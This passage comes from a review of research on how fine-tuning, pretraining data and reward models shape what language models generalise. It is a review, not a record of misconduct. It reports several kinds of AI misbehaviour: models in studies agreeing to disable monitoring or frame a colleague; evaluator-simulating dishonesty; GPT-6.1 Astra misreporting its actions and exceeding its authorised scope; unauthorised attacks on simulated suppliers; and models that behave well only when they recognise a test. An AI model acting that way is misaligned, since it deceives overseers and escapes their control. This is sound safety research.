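3. The average internal state for the helpful answers, subtracted from the average for the evil ones, gives the vector e.
4. During fine-tuning, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the internal state h:

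h̃ = h + α × e.

The number α sets the strength of the added vector. Because the vector already supplies the bad trait, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it. The designer removes the vector after training.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences against broad misalignment, using harmful code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. Steering prevented the misalignment in supervised fine-tuning and kept answers coherent, but it also interfered with learning the narrow behaviour and could stop a model from learning a task by reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting worked well in a model with 32 billion parameters but less well in one with 7 billion.

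*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Fine-tuning on data that showed a bad trait raised the trait's frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%, and steering during training only partly suppressed it. The task may have been harder because the models were trained on the trait directly instead of through a narrow example. Steering also mostly improved the models' results on other safety tests, though not those of a Llama model trained to be sycophantic. Each result comes from a single run.

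The best method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison keeps the harmful examples and mixes in harmless ones. It chooses those that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does, using

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small number that keeps chance variation from dominating. An answer with a loss of 2 under the misaligned models and 1 under the aligned one scores about 1, while an answer that both find equally likely scores 0. This requires no description of the flaw, but someone has to train misaligned models for the comparison, using examples of bad behaviour from other fields.

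### Training a model to recognise its own writing

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tried a defence that doesn't mention the flaw. They trained a model on 2,000 examples, each containing an article and two summaries, to pick the summary it had written over one by an older Claude model.

The idea came from a side effect of narrow training that Tagade and colleagues observed. After training on bad data, most of their models gave many different and often false answers to "Who are you?", and nearly all fell to about chance at recognising their own summaries. Tagade and colleagues conclude that narrow training destabilises the assistant's usual character, whereas Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think it strengthens a malicious one.

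Self-recognition training before the bad data reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 on all four measures: truthfulness, answers to open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. Training first on correct financial or medical advice made the model less truthful. In the other two models, self-recognition training was usually the best or nearly the best protection, though training on correct medical advice did better in one case.

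Self-recognition reversed existing misalignment about as well as other remedies did. In GPT-4.1 models already trained on unusual tastes, it cut average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did correct advice and general-knowledge questions. It was less effective when narrow training had left a model's description of itself intact, as in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code.

To test whether an unstable identity contributes to misalignment, Tagade and colleagues trained models on the same summaries with randomly assigned labels. This training made misalignment worse in the two models they could measure, whether it came before or after the bad data. Random labels might damage the models in other ways, so the result doesn't prove their explanation.

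The designer only needs to know which text the model wrote. But the method protects whatever character the model already has. If earlier training gave it the wrong values, recognising its own summaries wouldn't correct those values.

### Changing what the model reads first

Designers can also change the pretraining text and leave the later training data alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that were pretrained on different amounts of writing about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs faced a difficult choice and acted either well or badly. The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action. They had based the documents on only some of these test questions.

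| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions behind the documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples therefore affected choices that the documents didn't cover. After both models had the same later training and were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on the documents still made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

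Unlike the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, these models shared both an architecture and later training, so the experiment shows that pretraining text alone can change a model's later choices. However, it measured answers to two-option questions, not actions in longer tasks. After later training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so the effect is more complicated than copying.

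This method requires a good deal of knowledge in advance. The researchers started with 2,671 scenarios, and someone had to decide the preferred action in each before language models could write thousands of documents per scenario in which the AI took that action. People therefore fix much of the basis for generalising by hand, through the documents, and pretraining extends it to similar scenarios.

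### Misalignment that returns in context

A model can pass the usual tests after one of these fixes and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three common fixes: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked GPT-4o models ordinary questions, then repeated them with a cue from the bad data. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

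| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The first row compares a question about being bored on a road trip with one about being bored on a fishing trip. The other rows average over eight questions. In the second case, mixing in good data hid most of the problem, while training on good data afterwards nearly removed it.

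After inoculation prompting, harmless instructions and even instructions with the opposite meaning can trigger the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data included harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the same format. With inoculation, most copies almost never did so without the inoculation instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it. Some copies also did so under an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

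Dubiński and colleagues explain that training can lower the loss by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or only in contexts like those in the data. The fixes mainly reduce the change that applies everywhere. In the invented Spanish example, suppose half the rise in log odds applies only when the instruction is present. The model then answers in Spanish about 2% of the time without the instruction and still 99% of the time with it.

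Inoculation thus raises the original problem again. The training data contain bad behaviour under one instruction, but don't determine which other instructions count as similar. That depends on the model's own measure of similarity, which the designer doesn't set by choosing the instruction.

The triggers were weaker under conditions closer to those in which companies use inoculation. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written itself, the original instruction brought out misalignment in 11.6% of its responses, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. In a DeepSeek model, training on answers that included the reasoning behind them lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test persona vectors and used only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic that inoculation reduced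 emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's reinforcement learning.

### Automated searches for a fix

Designers can specify tests and have AI agents search for training that improves the results, instead of choosing a method in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this at Anthropic for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, social bias and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and learned from the scores. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test examples.

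The agents tried to improve three to five safety tests at once. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions. This mean is a root of the fractions' product, so it is zero if any fraction is zero, and a method that fixed only the easiest test scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability.

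The fixes carried over to unseen cases. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations used as a further check. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the result didn't generalise. The range of tests was therefore a large part of what the designers set by hand.

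Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 of these examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten problems, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements in any of the models would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

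The approach depends on someone being able to measure the failure, because the agents have no score to improve if nobody has noticed the unwanted generalisation. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that existing tests can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor the agents notice.

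## What tests can reveal before deployment

Developers can redirect a bad generalisation only after someone has noticed it. If nobody fixed the basis in advance, they have to find out which one the model learned, preferably before release. Scores on the training data won't show this. In the example where the correct answers were long and the wrong ones short, learners with opposite preferences had identical training scores.

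The most direct test uses cases that separate features which coincided in training. A choice between a short correct answer and a long wrong one immediately tells those learners apart, but someone has to suspect length first. (Christian and colleagues' exhaustive token search needs no such suspicion, but it covers only one-word answers.)

Testing in a held-out domain takes less foresight. Developers might train a reward model on cooking questions and test it on legal ones. However, if the better legal answers are also longer, a model that scores answers by their length will pass. Developers can also inspect a model's internal state to see which features its score depends on, if they can tell what those features represent.

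### Passing in a new domain for the wrong reason

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tried all of these approaches on reward models built from LLaMA-30B, an early Meta language model. For each of 69 pairs of instruction sets, they fine-tuned a model on one set, then had it pick the better of two responses to instructions from the other.

The models did well in many new domains. One trained only on Python programming problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history. They did much worse on cases designed to separate features that usually occur together. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks, without using capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that broke the instruction to earn the money. They also favoured accurate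 answers when the instruction was explicitly to give wrong ones. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned features that usually accompany following instructions.

To investigate which features the fine-tuned models relied on, Clymer and colleagues had the original LLaMA-30B choose whichever response was more predictable as text. The fine-tuned models agreed with this choice in 70% of test cases but picked the right response in only 66%. Models whose training data more strongly rewarded choosing predictable text were only slightly more likely to repeat the mistakes this shortcut causes (a correlation of 0.2), so its usefulness in training seems to explain little of the agreement. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning readily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, though they call their evidence for this weak.

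Larger models did better in new domains but, on average, no better on the cases designed to separate features. Results from small models still helped predict those of large ones. Across the 69 pairs, the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.74 with that of the 3-billion model and at 0.95 with that of the 13-billion model.

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 difficult pairs into a benchmark called GENIES. They used it to compare ordinary fine-tuning with methods that read a judgment from the model's internal state. One of these, mass mean shift, finds the direction from the average state for bad responses to the average for good ones, then scores new responses along it. The benchmark measures

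gain = (accuracy after training − accuracy without training) / best attainable accuracy,

where the best attainable accuracy comes from training on the test domain itself. Mass mean shift gained 12% and ordinary fine-tuning 4%, out of a possible 48%. When the training and test data came from the same domain, ordinary fine-tuning was ahead, with 94% accuracy against 86%. A better score in a familiar domain therefore didn't mean better generalisation.

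The comparison on GENIES somewhat favours the alternatives, because the researchers chose pairs on which ordinary fine-tuning had done badly. Even so, mass mean shift performed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs, and the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions. Two other methods, which gained 4% and 9%, compared internal states for texts that differed only in a final "yes" or "no", so that length and tone couldn't explain the difference.

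### What a benchmark score predicts

LLaMA-30B is far weaker than current models. Researchers have since built many other tests for reward models, covering typos, other languages and misleading style. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's results in use. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one right answer from four.

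One kind of test checks for preferences that a reward model shouldn't have. For example, if the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven existing tests, which mostly measure skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87, so the scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation.

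The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models. Among those suited to the chatbot, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the chatbot, because they came from a different fine-tuned version of Llama. They therefore advise engineers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

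### How a small error becomes a large loss

Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model can have low error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret. The data consist of answers a chatbot usually gives, but optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, which the chatbot may almost never have given.

For example, suppose one in a thousand of a chatbot's answers is gibberish, and the rest are split evenly between good and poor. A good answer is worth 0.8, a poor one 0.4 and gibberish 0. The reward model scores good and poor answers correctly but gives gibberish a score of 1. Its average error is only 0.001, and a test on 1,000 random answers has a 37% chance of including no gibberish.

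RLHF multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by exp(score / β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour.

| Use of the reward model | Share of gibberish | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| Picking the best of 16 answers | 1.6% | 0.79 |
| Training with β = 0.05 | 9.9% | 0.72 |
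| Training with β = 0.02 | 97.8% | 0.02 |
| Training without a penalty | 100% | 0 |

The reward model is the same in every row, so its test score can't show whether using it will help or do harm. An average error below 0.0008 would prevent the worst outcome here, because the reward model couldn't score gibberish above good answers. But if only one answer in a million were gibberish, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller for the same guarantee. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their tests, which measure average accuracy, whereas a reward model used for training has to perform well in the worst case.

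### When every evaluation is correct

Even a perfect score on every test can leave the learned goal uncertain. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that answer questions, including questions whose answers the developers can't check. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable.

In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A system that predicts whether code is correct matches every label, and so does one that predicts what the engineer will say. The two systems give different predictions only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

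Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. A distribution here is a version of the environment, such as one with only simple code. The impossibility theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
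2. The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions but does make some under at least one other.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that act optimally under the training distributions. This means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The theorem's conclusion is that the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

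The proof doesn't show that training will produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, or even that it probably will. It assumes that training is indifferent between agents that perform equally well, so it only has to show that such an agent also does perfectly in training. Real training has an inductive bias, which might favour honesty, but developers would need evidence of that bias beyond correct answers in training. The paper's abstract omits the assumption of indifference and claims that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

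The model also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it directly observes. These assumptions make honesty easier to define, so dropping them would probably not make the problem easier.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, then, under some further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally will be dishonest.

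More tests can narrow the ambiguity. For example, a developer could plant a fault that the engineer would miss, to distinguish a system that detects faults from one that predicts what the engineer would find. A system that predicts what the developer knows would still pass. It would differ from an honest system only on faults that the developer doesn't know about either.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

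OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts.

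The cause is less well established. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its "early assessment" was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a plain answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.2 higher. Training favours flattery once the ratings carry more than a third of the total weight in the reward.

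OpenAI's account gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so their individual effects remain conjecture. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause, based on a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery.

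If OpenAI's explanation is right, its trial with users was a poor check for flattery, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that may have encouraged flattery in training.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's pre-release tests found that its GPT-6.1 Astra model was more deceptive than its predecessor, so the company cancelled a launch planned for October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. It also used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both reports draw on a *Wall Street Journal* article that interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

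OpenAI had not identified the cause of the deceptive behaviour when it announced the decision to cancel the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Keeping the base model suggests OpenAI thinks later training can fix the problem, but it doesn't show where the problem began.

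The model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, which may be a clue. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain says it is difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. Perhaps training rewarded persistence in tasks where the limits rarely got in the way, and so did little to teach the model to stop at them. This is conjecture, but it would resemble the other cases where two features coincided in training.

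OpenAI knew more about what to look for than it had with GPT-4o. By September 2026 its agents had already broken into outside systems, so unauthorised actions were an obvious thing to test for. After the GPT-4o update, the company had also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when trials with users looked good, and the Astra decision is consistent with that promise.

### Models that recognise a test

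Behavioural tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. The model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model's behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

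A model that recognises a test could behave either worse or better than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but harmless, and went ahead. A model that knows the targets are simulated may attack them more readily than it would attack real ones. But training that punishes bad behaviour in tests could teach a model to behave well only when it recognises one. If such a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, the measured rate will be 1%. More tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no closer to 10%.

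Inspecting a model's internal state could help, because it doesn't rely on the model behaving naturally. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback on honesty. The GENIES results show that these methods can easily pick out the wrong feature, although the model tested was from 2023. Another option is to predict a model's preferences from its training history, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents, but each agent had trained on only one or two goals.
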